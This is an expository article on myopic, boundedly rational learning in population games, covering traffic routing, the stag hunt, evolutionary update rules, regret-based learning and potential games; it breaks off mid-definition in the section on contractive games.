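# Bounded rationality in multi-agent learning: agents that respond to others' current behaviour without forecasting it

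## Acting on what others do now, without forecasting what they will do

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time and computing power. In multi-agent learning, several decision makers, who may be people or programs, adjust to one another at the same time. Much of the research that combines the two subjects assumes that each participant looks at what the others are doing now, or have done so far, and picks something that works well against it, without trying to work out how the others will adapt. Biologists, economists, computer scientists and traffic engineers all use such models. The assumption leaves open whether the adjustment ever settles, whether the group does well with nobody organising it, and what happens when a participant does think ahead.

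### Two roads to work

A small traffic problem introduces most of the vocabulary. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015), a handbook survey, opens with commuters choosing routes through a highway network. Suppose the network has only two roads. A share x of the drivers use road A, where the trip takes 10 + 20x minutes, and the rest use road B, where it takes 20 + 20(1 − x) minutes. Road A is faster when empty, and both roads slow as they fill.

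Each driver is an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes a choice, and the two roads are the strategies. A payoff is the number an agent wants to maximise, which for a driver is the negative of the travel time. It depends only on which road the driver takes and how many others take it. Game theorists therefore summarise everyone's behaviour in a population state, the share of agents using each strategy at a given time. With two roads, the single number x is enough to describe this state.

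A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given how the others behave. If half the drivers are on each road, road A takes 20 minutes and road B takes 30, so taking road A is the best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Sandholm's notation, Fᵢ(x) is the payoff to strategy i at population state x, and x is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy i in use satisfies Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every alternative j. When both roads carry traffic, their travel times must therefore be equal, so 10 + 20x = 20 + 20(1 − x), which gives x = 0.75 and 25 minutes for every driver. This is the only equilibrium, because a driver could save ten minutes by switching to B if everyone took A, and thirty minutes by switching to A if everyone took B. Since the definition considers only one agent moving alone, an equilibrium does not necessarily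 minimize total travel time, and this one does not.

### Myopia and inertia

Sandholm uses two assumptions, inertia and myopia, to explain how a city full of drivers would reach the equilibrium at x = 0.75. Inertia means that agents only occasionally consider switching, which is natural when the choice is one of many in their lives and gets little of their attention. Myopia means that agents act on the information they have about current conditions, so they respond to others' present or past behaviour without trying to forecast how it will change.

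Sandholm calls the two assumptions "mutually reinforcing". If the others change slowly, an action that works well now will probably still work well soon, so an agent loses little by not forecasting. The example of the two roads shows how much this depends on the others changing slowly.

Without inertia, every driver chooses the best response to the previous day's travel times. On day 0 everyone drives on B, which takes 40 minutes, while A is empty and would take 10. On day 1 everyone switches to A, which now takes 30 minutes, while B would take 20. On day 2 they all go back to B. Traffic alternates between the roads forever, because each driver picks the road that was faster the day before and so does everyone else, which makes it the slower one. The average trip takes 35 minutes, ten more than in equilibrium.

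Now let only a tenth of the drivers reconsider each day, using exactly the same reasoning:

| Day | Share on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 12.0 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| 13 | 0.75 (just under) | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 25.4 | 24.6 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 23.9 | 26.1 |

The share on A climbs for two weeks, overshoots slightly, and then fluctuates between 0.675 and 0.775. The two travel times never again differ by more than three minutes. If one driver in a hundred reconsiders each day, the range narrows to 0.7425 to 0.7525.

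With inertia, the drivers reason as they did before, but their information is more accurate. Those who move to A on day 1 expect 10 minutes and find 12, while B still takes 38. Without inertia, the same estimate is off by 20 minutes, and the faster road becomes the slower one by the next day. With inertia, outdated figures lead drivers to the wrong road only when traffic is already close to equilibrium, where the wrong choice adds very little travel time.

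Blume (1995), in *EVOLUTIONARY EQUILIBRIUM WITH FORWARD-LOOKING PLAYERS*, examined whether myopia can be derived from inertia instead of assumed. His players hold correct expectations about the future and discount it, so a payoff counts for less the later it arrives. Very impatient players behave myopically. In one of his two models, where pairs of players meet for an instant and collect a payoff, even extremely patient players behave myopically if chances to revise a strategy are rare enough. In the other model, partners stay together and earn a continuous flow of payoff, and rare revision does not have that effect. How well slow adjustment justifies myopia therefore depends on how the agents meet.

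### Equilibrium analysis and perfect foresight

Traditional game theory reaches x = 0.75 more directly, by assuming that players fully understand the game and correctly anticipate how everyone else will act. Sandholm considers this assumption too demanding in many applications, especially those with large numbers of participants. In the two-road example, drivers would have to know both travel-time formulas and expect, on the first morning, that exactly three quarters of them would choose A.

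Intelligence alone does not give players correct expectations about each other. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) split Nash equilibrium into two requirements: each player responds optimally to some belief about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Rational players meet the first requirement but can fail the second, even if they all know that they are all rational, because nothing makes their expectations agree.

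John Nash offered two readings of the equilibrium concept he introduced. In the rational reading, players who know the structure of the game use its solution to predict what will happen. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, credits this reading with bringing rational expectations into the theory. In the "mass-action" reading, which the essay *evolution and the low road to nash* quotes, participants only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies", and need not know the whole game or go through complex reasoning. Myopic adjustment is a way to make this second reading explicit and check whether it works.

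The difference between the positions is clearer in a game with two equilibria than in the road example. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) uses the Stag Hunt as a standard example. Two hunters each choose to hunt hare or stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets a sure payoff of, say, 2. A hunter who chooses stag gets, say, 3 if the other also chooses stag, and nothing otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. The Nash equilibrium concept alone gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

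When hunters in a large population are paired at random, the expected payoff from hunting stag is 3 times the share of stag hunters, so it exceeds the payoff from hunting hare whenever that share is above two thirds. Myopic hunters all end up hunting stag if the share starts above two thirds and hare if it starts below. A population already hunting stag continues to do so.

In *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (1995), Matsui and Matsuyama kept the assumption of inertia but dropped myopia. Their players must commit to an action for a while, and they choose it to maximise expected discounted payoffs. Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008) explain in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* that chances to revise arrive at random, and an agent who gets one forecasts the whole future path of the population and picks the strategy that will do best over the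 commitment ahead. A perfect foresight path is one along which all these forecasts come true.

Suppose everyone is hunting stag and comes to believe that each hunter will switch to hare at the next opportunity. If time is measured in units of the average commitment, the share still hunting stag after time t is e⁻ᵗ. Let θ be the discount rate multiplied by the average length of a commitment, which Oyama and colleagues call the degree of friction. Under their payoff formula, an agent who stays with stag expects 3(1 + θ)/(2 + θ). For very patient agents this is about 1.5, because on average only about half of the partners they meet during a commitment will still be hunting stag. Hare pays 2, so everyone switches and the belief comes true. With these payoffs, this escape from stag hunting works for any θ below 1.

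The reverse belief cannot move a population from hare to stag. If hare hunters expect everyone to turn to stag, hunting stag is worth 3/(2 + θ), which is never more than 1.5 and too little to make them switch. Matsui and Matsuyama showed that this asymmetry holds for two-strategy coordination games in general. When friction is small, expectations can move a society towards the risk-dominant action but never away from it. The risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action.

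With foresight, hunters who would have kept earning 3 under myopia can end up earning 2, because each expects the others to give up stag. If everyone instead expects the others to keep hunting stag, that forecast also comes true, so the prediction is less definite, with at least two possible futures from the same starting point. Sandholm describes perfect foresight dynamics as adjustment within a dynamic equilibrium, in contrast to the disequilibrium adjustment of myopic agents. Agents with perfect foresight must anticipate an entire path correctly, which is a stronger form of the requirement that the myopic approach set out to avoid.

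Recent work studies cases between these positions. *Forward-looking evolutionary game dynamics subject to exploration cost* (2026) treats myopia as one end of a scale, reached by setting the discount rate in its model to a hundred million. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, let agents compare current payoffs with those of a smoothed version of the population state. In their traffic example, this works like a toll on growing congestion, so drivers react to the trend on a road as well as its present delay, without needing a theory of why other drivers move. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study learners who can work out which small change of strategy would raise their payoff fastest and who make only that change. They place such learners between the perfectly rational players of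 classical economics and the pure imitators of evolutionary biology.

### Selfishness, information, memory and planning

Wolfe and Plotkin describe their learners as selfish and myopic, two independent properties. Selfishness concerns whose payoff an agent cares about, while myopia concerns what it expects others to do. They mention earlier work in which learners gave some weight to the whole group's average payoff, which made them less selfish but no less myopic. The stag hunters with perfect foresight care only about themselves but look far ahead.

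A myopic agent can still be well informed. Sandholm classifies update rules, which determine when an agent reconsiders its strategy and what it switches to, by how much the agent must know to follow them. Some rules require the payoff of only one strategy, while others require the current payoffs of all strategies. A driver who can see every current delay in the city on a live map is still myopic if she chooses her route from that map alone.

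A player can draw on a long memory of others' actions without forecasting how their behaviour will change. Under fictitious play, an old and much-studied rule, each player chooses a best response to the average of others' past actions. On day 100, a driver following this rule weighs all 99 earlier days. Fudenberg and Levine still class it as myopic learning, because the player treats the others' behaviour as draws from a fixed but unknown distribution and uses more data only to estimate that distribution more precisely.

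People can plan far ahead without forecasting what others will do. *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (Buckley and Vladimirsky, 2025) compares several ways of modelling how people choose their number of contacts during an epidemic. In what it calls stroboscopic planning, a person weighs the value of social contact against the risk of illness over a planning period that can last weeks, but assumes that infections will stay at today's level throughout. A little later, the person checks the infection level again and makes a new plan. In mean-field games, which are models with infinitely many small players, each person instead predicts the course of the epidemic that everyone's choices will jointly produce.

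### Are such agents too naive?

People have long complained about this assumption. In 1838 Augustin Cournot described two competing firms that each set their output to suit the other's current output. According to Streb, Cournot's account of how the firms reach a stable point led to endless discussions because the firms did not use the information available to them.

Fudenberg and Levine repeat an example that illustrates the complaint. Two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Both use fictitious play, and both start out believing that the other is slightly more likely to choose B, so both choose A. Each player's average of the other's choices then tips towards A, so both choose B, then both choose A again, without end. They earn nothing in any round, although the pattern is easy to predict. Fudenberg and Levine think it is reasonable to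 start by assuming a stable environment, but they do not expect people to keep that assumption when it so obviously fails.

One justification for assuming that agents don't forecast is that people behave this way. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) adopts a rule in which individuals always switch to whatever maximises their current payoff, and cites experimental social psychology for the claim that people typically maximise payoffs myopically. The more common justification is that the population is large. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) consider a large population in which players meet at random and anonymously. A player's action may influence today's opponent, but the two are unlikely to meet again for a long time, so the player gains little from that influence. Players also have little to gain from influencing others if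 everyone sees only the totals for the whole population, since one player hardly changes them. In a city of 10,000 drivers, one more car on road A lengthens the trip there by about an eighth of a second, so no driver has a reason to accept a slower trip today in order to influence tomorrow's traffic.

This answers half of the objection well. A fully forward-looking agent considers how others will respond to what it does now, and in a large crowd one agent's action causes almost no response. But an agent can predict the crowd without having any influence on it. When the whole city flips between the roads, a single driver who notices the pattern can take the empty road every day and average 15 minutes while everyone else averages 35. Only inertia removes that opportunity, because when a tenth of the drivers reconsider each day, neither road's travel time changes by more than two minutes overnight.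 The charge of naivety is therefore justified where everyone moves at once or play follows a regular, visible cycle, but it is much weaker for a large crowd that changes slowly.

Fudenberg and Levine point out that when the same two agents face each other every period, each may try to influence what the other does next, so the size of the population can't justify acting myopically. Even in a large population, a sufficiently patient player may have reason not to act myopically. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, added one rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own encounters by a version of fictitious play. The rational player sometimes did better by not acting myopically, because behaviour in such a population can spread from player to player.

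## How individual rules move a whole population

The drivers on the two roads all followed one update rule, switching to whichever road had been faster the day before. They could instead copy a neighbour who gets to work sooner, or try a road at random and keep it if it is better. To compare such rules, game theorists turn each one into an equation for how the population state changes.

### From single switches to an equation

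In Sandholm's model, each agent has an alarm clock that rings at random times, on average R times per unit of time. When its clock rings, an agent using strategy i switches to another strategy j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R. The switch rate from i to j, ρᵢⱼ, may depend on current payoffs and on the population state x. An update rule specifies the switch rate for every ordered pair of strategies.

Take N agents and a short stretch of time dt. About NR dt clocks ring. A share xᵢ of them belong to agents using strategy i, and a fraction ρᵢⱼ/R of those agents move to j, which makes Nxᵢρᵢⱼ dt switches from i to j. The clock rate R has cancelled out. Adding up all the arrivals at strategy i, subtracting all the departures and dividing by N and dt gives the mean dynamic:

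dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

The left side is the speed at which the share using strategy i changes. The symbol Σⱼ means a sum over all the other strategies j. The first sum is the inflow, in which each share xⱼ is multiplied by the rate ρⱼᵢ at which its members switch to i. The second term is the outflow, the share using i multiplied by the total rate at which its members leave.

Suppose drivers on the two roads reconsider at a rate of 0.1 per day and choose the faster road. While road A is faster, drivers leave B at rate 0.1 and nobody leaves A, so the share x on road A follows dx/dt = 0.1(1 − x). If road A starts empty, x reaches 0.75 after 13.9 days and stays there, because any further driver would make B faster. The day-by-day version reached 0.75 at about the same time but then overshot, because a tenth of the drivers moved together each morning. In the mean dynamic, drivers move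 one after another, and each sees up-to-date travel times.

### How far a finite population strays

The mean dynamic describes expected movement, and real agents who reconsider at random will depart from it somewhat. If each of 10,000 drivers has a one-in-ten chance of reconsidering on the first day, about 1,000 will reconsider, give or take 30. The share on road A is then 0.10, with a typical error of 0.003. With 100 drivers, the typical error is 0.03.

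A theorem that Sandholm credits to Kurtz (1970) makes this general. Let Xₜ be the actual state of a population of N agents at time t, and xₜ the solution of the mean dynamic from the same starting point. For any time span T and any tolerance ε > 0, the probability that Xₜ stays within ε of xₜ at every moment up to T approaches 1 as N grows. The theorem requires the mean dynamic to change gradually with the population state, without jumps, though later work extended it to some rules that do jump. It rests on the law of large numbers. One switch moves the state by only 1/N, and even a short interval contains many switches made under nearly the same conditions, so the randomness mostly averages out. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, later showed that the probability of straying further than ε before time T falls exponentially as N rises.

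The time span has to be fixed before the population is made large, because in a population of fixed size with unlimited time, every possible accident eventually happens. In the earlier stag hunt example, stag is the better choice as long as more than two thirds of the population hunts it. If hunters who reconsider pick the better option nine times in ten and otherwise pick the worse one by mistake, then under the mean dynamic a population at 90 per cent stag stays there forever. In a band of twelve, however, the chance that five or more are hunting hare by mistake at any moment is about 1 in 230. Hare is then the better choice, and most of those who reconsider next will choose it. In a population of 120, the chance that at least the same share is hunting hare by mistake is below one in a trillion.

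Benaïm and Weibull prove in general that once a large population is near a stable rest point of its mean dynamic, it stays nearby for a random time that exceeds an exponential function of the population size N. For a city of drivers, that may be longer than any period of practical interest. Chance can move the population away much sooner where the mean dynamic does not bring it back after a disturbance.

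### Responding to current payoffs

With two strategies, a sensible rule can only move the population towards the one with the higher current payoff. Sensible rules can move it in different directions once there are three strategies, and rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. Suppose a win gives a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and agents meet at random. If 0.5 of the population plays rock, 0.3 plays paper and 0.2 plays scissors, then rock beats the 0.2 and loses to the 0.3, so its expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for paper and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for scissors. The population's average payoff is zero.

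**Best response.** Agents who reconsider switch to the current best response, whatever they were using before. If each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the mean dynamic is

dx/dt = B(x) − x

where B(x) is the state in which everyone uses the best response to x. Here that is paper, so B(x) = (0, 1, 0), and the shares of rock, paper and scissors change at rates of −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. To follow this rule, an agent must know the current payoffs of all strategies, and know them exactly. When the two roads are nearly equal, a difference of one second is enough to send every reconsidering driver to the same road.

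**Logit, or smoothed best response.** Agents still favour better strategies but are less sensitive to small differences. An agent who reconsiders chooses strategy i with probability

exp(Fᵢ/η) / Σₖ exp(Fₖ/η)

where Fᵢ is the payoff to strategy i, the sum runs over all strategies k, and η is the noise level. The mean dynamic is this probability minus xᵢ. When η is close to zero, the rule is almost the same as best response, and when η is very large, agents choose almost at random. The formula also describes agents who do choose the best strategy, but only after a random shock of a particular kind has hit each payoff, such as a misjudged delay or a passing preference for one road. With η equal to one minute, a road that is 12 seconds faster attracts 55 per cent of reconsidering drivers. The price of this smoothness is that the population stops close to the Nash equilibrium, though not at it.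 On the two roads it stops with 72.6 per cent of drivers on A, which then takes 24.5 minutes, while B takes 25.5.

**Imitation of better-paid agents.** An agent who reconsiders looks at one other agent chosen at random. If the other earns more, the agent copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The chance of meeting someone who uses strategy j is xⱼ, so the switch rate is

ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊

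where [ ]₊ means the number in the brackets if it is positive and zero otherwise. Substituting this into the mean dynamic gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊

For each pair of strategies, only one of the two brackets can be positive, and the first minus the second is always just Fᵢ − Fⱼ. Since the shares xⱼ add up to 1, what remains is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)

where F̄ is the population's average payoff. This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection. A strategy's share grows, in percentage terms, at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average. In the example the rates of change are 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 for rock, 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09 for paper and 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04 for scissors.

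An imitator needs to know only its own payoff and that of one other agent. Sandholm (2005), in *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists two rules that need even less information and lead to the same equation. In one, agents copy a random agent without checking its payoff, and do so more often the worse they are doing themselves. In the other, they ignore their own payoff and copy more readily the better the other agent is doing. An observer who sees only the population shares therefore can't tell which of these rules the agents are using.

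**Pairwise comparison.** The agent picks a candidate strategy from a list of all the strategies, compares its payoff with that of the current one, and switches at a rate equal to the gain:

ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊

The result is the Smith dynamic, after M. J. Smith, who used it in 1984 to model drivers in highway networks:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊

This rule differs from the imitation rule only in lacking the factor xⱼ, because the candidate comes from a list regardless of its popularity. The agent again needs to know only two payoffs. In the example, rock players move to paper at rate 0.4, and scissors players move to paper at rate 0.5 and to rock at rate 0.1. Rock therefore gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, a net change of −0.18. Paper gains 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and scissors loses 0.12.

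Under an older rule, from Brown and von Neumann (1950), agents compare the candidate strategy's payoff with the population's average payoff. Sandholm considers this less credible as a model of behaviour, because agents could hardly know the average unless a planner published it.

### Rules for a single learner

The numbers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can also be the probabilities that a single agent plays rock, paper and scissors. Researchers who study learning programs mostly use this reading, often with only a few players who meet repeatedly.

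Gradient ascent adjusts such probabilities, or any other strategy made up of continuous numbers, by a small step in the direction that raises the learner's own payoff fastest. Wolfe and Plotkin, whose subject is cooperation in a repeated dilemma, write the rule as

new strategy = Proj(old strategy + α × gradient)

where α is the learning rate, the gradient lists how much the payoff would change per unit of change in each number, and Proj returns the result to the nearest permitted strategy if the step has gone outside. The learner computes the gradient with everyone else's strategy held fixed, and this is where the myopia enters. A program that treats the other learners in this way, as a fixed part of its environment, is a naive learner. It needs to know the slope of its own payoff at its current strategy, and nothing about strategies further away.

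In rock-paper-scissors, the slope for each action is that action's payoff. If a learner and the population it faces both play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the learner changes its probabilities at rates of −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. The projection dynamic is a population version of this rule. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (2026) derives both the projection dynamic and the replicator equation from individual switch rates.

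Other rules for single learners aim at low regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight. If u(a, sₜ) is the payoff to action a when the others do sₜ in round t, and aₜ is what the agent actually did, then regret after T rounds is

maxₐ Σₜ u(a, sₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, sₜ)

Suppose that over ten rounds an opponent played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, and that the agent lost 3 points overall. Playing paper every round would have earned 5 − 2 = 3 points, so the agent's regret is 3 − (−3) = 6. This calculation assumes the opponent would have made the same ten moves, even though a real opponent would probably have reacted to repeated paper. An agent with low regret has therefore done well against what the others did, but may have missed a chance to influence them.

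Multiplicative weights is the best-known rule with a regret guarantee. The agent gives every action a weight, multiplies it after each round by exp(α × the payoff that action would have earned), and plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. This amounts to a logit choice based on total past payoffs instead of current ones. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the rule's regret after T rounds grows no faster than √(T log n), where n is the number of actions. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound for three actions is about 10 after 100 rounds and 105 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, but it requires the agent to find out after each round what every action would have earned.

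For small α, multiplying by exp(αF) is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 + αF, so multiplicative weights follows the replicator equation. One step with α = 0.1 from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), against a population in that state, gives (0.495, 0.309, 0.196), which matches the imitators' result to three decimal places. Cross's rule is even simpler and has the same limit. A learner who earns a payoff u between 0 and 1 moves a fraction αu of the probability on its other actions to the action it took, and needs to know only that payoff. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that for small α this learner stays close to the replicator equation over any fixed time span. The equation therefore covers natural selection, people copying one another, and reinforcement learning by a single program.

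Regret matching, another rule from this group, plays each action in proportion to how much more it would have earned than the agent did, and gives zero probability to actions that would have earned less. After the ten rounds above, rock would have earned 2 more than the agent did, paper 6 more and scissors 1 more, so in the next round the agent plays them with probabilities 2/9, 6/9 and 1/9.

### Where fictitious play belongs

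Fictitious play uses the same choice as the best-response rule but applies it to the average of the others' past actions, which changes more slowly as the record gets longer. If zₜ is the average after t rounds and aₜ₊₁ is the next action, then

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (aₜ₊₁ − zₜ)/(t + 1)

When two players use the rule and have the same record, aₜ₊₁ is the best response to zₜ, so the record follows the best-response dynamic in steps that shrink over time. Suppose the record is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) after ten rounds. Both players now play paper, and the record moves to (0.455, 0.364, 0.182). After a thousand rounds with the same average, one more paper would raise paper's share by only 0.0007. Benaïm and Weibull point out that a population process doesn't slow down this way, because each switch moves the state by 1/N however long the process has run.

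Only the record slows down. The players' choices can still jump between actions, even while their average comes close to an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 rounds, both players had shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium of one half, but they were still switching between heads and tails in ever longer runs.

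A player that uses all of the past can still have high regret. In Fudenberg and Levine's example, two players earn nothing because they keep choosing the same letter. Each would have earned 1 in every second round by sticking to A, so each has a regret of 50 after 100 rounds. Adding small random shocks to the payoffs before each choice, as in logit, removes the problem. Sandholm notes that under this stochastic version, no fixed action would have raised a player's average payoff by more than a small amount. Players do not forecast change in either version.

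### The same incentives, different motion

The table compares five rules at the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where rock has a payoff of −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2. The last column shows the state after a time step of 0.1.

| Rule | What the agent must know | Rate of change (rock, paper, scissors) | State after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | All current payoffs, exactly | −0.50, +0.70, −0.20 | 0.450, 0.370, 0.180 |
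| Logit, η = 0.5 | All current payoffs, roughly | −0.25, +0.25, 0.00 | 0.475, 0.325, 0.200 |
| Imitation (replicator) | Own payoff and one other agent's | −0.05, +0.09, −0.04 | 0.495, 0.309, 0.196 |
| Pairwise comparison (Smith) | Own payoff and one candidate's | −0.18, +0.30, −0.12 | 0.482, 0.330, 0.188 |
| Gradient ascent | Slope of own payoff | −0.10, +0.30, −0.20 | 0.490, 0.330, 0.180 |

Differences in overall speed matter little, because having agents revise their choices more often would remove them. The direction in which the population moves depends on the rule. Under best response, rock and scissors players switch away at the same rate, so the two strategies lose players in proportion to their shares, 5 to 2. Under imitation the ratio is 5 to 4, because scissors is doing worse and its players are more likely to copy someone else. Gradient ascent ignores how common each action is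 and reduces the share of scissors by twice as much as that of rock. Under logit at this noise level, the share of scissors doesn't change, because agents choose it by mistake as often as others give it up.

In every row, growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated. Sandholm treats this as the basic requirement for a reasonable rule, but it is weak enough that rules meeting it can move a population along very different paths. In this game, the replicator equation moves the population around a closed loop forever, while best response, logit and pairwise comparison all bring it to equal shares.

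Nobody knows exactly which rule people use, so a conclusion that depends on the rule looks arbitrary. Sandholm accepts this objection where results depend on fine details, but replies that similar rules produce similar aggregate behaviour. It may then be enough to know that people imitate, for example, without knowing their exact switch rates. The rock-paper-scissors example supports this reply only within a family of rules. Imitation and pairwise comparison differ by a single factor in the formula, but they lead to different long-run outcomes.

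### Why imitation never revives an unused strategy

Imitators cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. In the replicator equation, a strategy's growth is proportional to its current share xᵢ, so a strategy with zero share cannot grow, however high its payoff would be. If every driver is on road B, drivers who choose by copying others never find out how much faster the empty road A is, because there is no one on A to copy. They all stay on B, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium.

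Such a state is fragile. If even one driver strays onto A, others will see her arrive half an hour early and copy her. But A's share of drivers grows slowly at first, because its growth is proportional to its current size. The share takes about as long to grow from one driver in 10,000 to one in 1,000 as it does from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

In a finite population, a strategy can also vanish by chance. *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (2025) notes that under its imitation-type rules, a strategy that has disappeared never comes back. Rock-paper-scissors is especially prone to losing strategies this way, because the replicator equation moves the population along a closed loop and doesn't pull it back after a disturbance. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) describes how random switches push the population from one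 loop to another until one strategy has no users left. In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) found that two of the three types eventually die out in any finite population, although the corresponding equations predict that all three coexist.

Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, measured how long a population of N agents takes to lose one of its three strategies. They simulated two imitation rules and a birth-death process, and in all three the first extinction came after about 0.54N² individual updates on average. That is 5,400 updates for 100 agents, or 54 per agent. For 10,000 agents it is 5,400 per agent, so the replicator equation is a good guide for a long time and then fails completely. When they made the payoff for a win larger than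 the penalty for a loss, which pulls the population back towards equal shares, the time to extinction grew exponentially with N.

Strategies that have died out can return if agents depart even slightly from pure imitation. Sandholm considered agents who usually copy others but sometimes pick a candidate strategy from the full list, as in pairwise comparison. However rarely they do this, the mean dynamic comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and drivers who have all stopped using road A will start using it again.

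## Theory: games in which adjustment settles

A mean dynamic may never settle, even if its only rest points are Nash equilibria. No theorem guarantees that myopic adjustment settles in every game, so game theorists prove convergence for one class of games at a time. Most of the proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction while agents adjust and stops changing only at an equilibrium.

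### Potential games

A potential game has a potential function, a single function of everyone's choices. When one agent alone switches strategy, the function changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. Sandholm traces the idea to a 1956 study of road traffic by Beckmann and colleagues. Rosenthal applied it to games with finitely many players in 1973, and Monderer and Shapley gave the general definition in 1996.

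Suppose only four drivers use the two roads, each making up a quarter of the traffic. Road A takes 15, 20, 25 or 30 minutes with one, two, three or four drivers, and road B takes 25, 30, 35 or 40. The potential is the sum of each road's travel times with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to the number now using that road. With all four drivers on B, the potential is 25 + 30 + 35 + 40 = 130.

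When a driver moves from B to A, the sum loses the last entry for B, which was her old travel time, and gains a new last entry for A, which is her new travel time. The other entries stay the same, so the sum falls by exactly the number of minutes she saves.

| Driver moving to A | Old time on B | New time on A | Minutes saved | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 15 | 25 | 105 |
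| Second | 35 | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| Third | 30 | 25 | 5 | 85 |
| Fourth | 25 | 30 | −5 | 90 |

Three drivers move and the fourth stays on B, which leaves everyone with a 25-minute trip. The same reasoning works for any number of drivers and roads. Each time a driver switches to a shorter trip, the sum falls, whether or not the driver knows it exists, so the drivers can never return to an earlier arrangement. There are finitely many arrangements, so the switching must end, and it can end only where no driver gains by moving alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

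In a large population, the sums become areas under the travel-time curves:

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ (10 + 20z) dz + ∫₀¹⁻ˣ (20 + 20z) dz

The first integral is 10x + 10x² and the second is 30 − 40x + 10x², so

f(x) = 20x² − 30x + 30

The slope of this function is 40x − 30, which is the travel time on A minus the travel time on B. While A is faster, the slope is negative, so f falls as drivers move to A. It falls from 30 when everyone is on B to its minimum of 18.75 at x = 0.75, where the slope is zero and the two roads take equally long, then rises to 20 when everyone is on A. The potential differs from the average travel time, which is 25 minutes at equilibrium, so minimising the potential may not minimise the average travel time.

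Under Sandholm's test, a game has a potential if and only if an extra user of strategy i affects the payoff of strategy j exactly as much as an extra user of j affects the payoff of i. Road networks meet this condition if all vehicles are alike, because two routes affect each other only through the stretches they share, and a car slows a shared stretch equally whichever route it follows. They can fail to meet it if lorries delay cars more than cars delay lorries.

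The proof covers many update rules at once. If payoffs are negative travel times, the potential changes sign and agents climb it instead of descending. Its rate of change under a mean dynamic is

df/dt = Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) × dxᵢ/dt

The potential rises whenever growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated, so best response, imitation and pairwise comparison all raise it until the population stops changing. The population state itself converges, not just its average over time. Agents who follow the logit rule raise a slightly different function that includes their noise, and they stop near an equilibrium. Agents who only imitate may stop before reaching an equilibrium if nobody still uses a good strategy.

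A potential can have several local peaks, and the one agents reach depends on where they start. In the stag hunt, let x be the share hunting stag. Stag pays 3x − 2 more than hare, so the potential is 1.5x² − 2x. It is 0 when everyone hunts hare, −0.67 when two thirds hunt stag, and −0.5 when everyone does. The lowest point, at two thirds, is the threshold from the first section. A population exactly at the threshold is also in equilibrium, but Sandholm shows that only isolated local peaks withstand small disturbances. The two-road example has a single equilibrium because both roads become slower as they fill.

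### Zero-sum and contractive games

In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential function, but it belongs to a class that Sandholm calls contractive games. In these games switching is self-defeating: when agents change strategy, the payoffs of the strategies they leave improve at least as much as the payoffs of those they adopt. Formally, for any two population states x and y,

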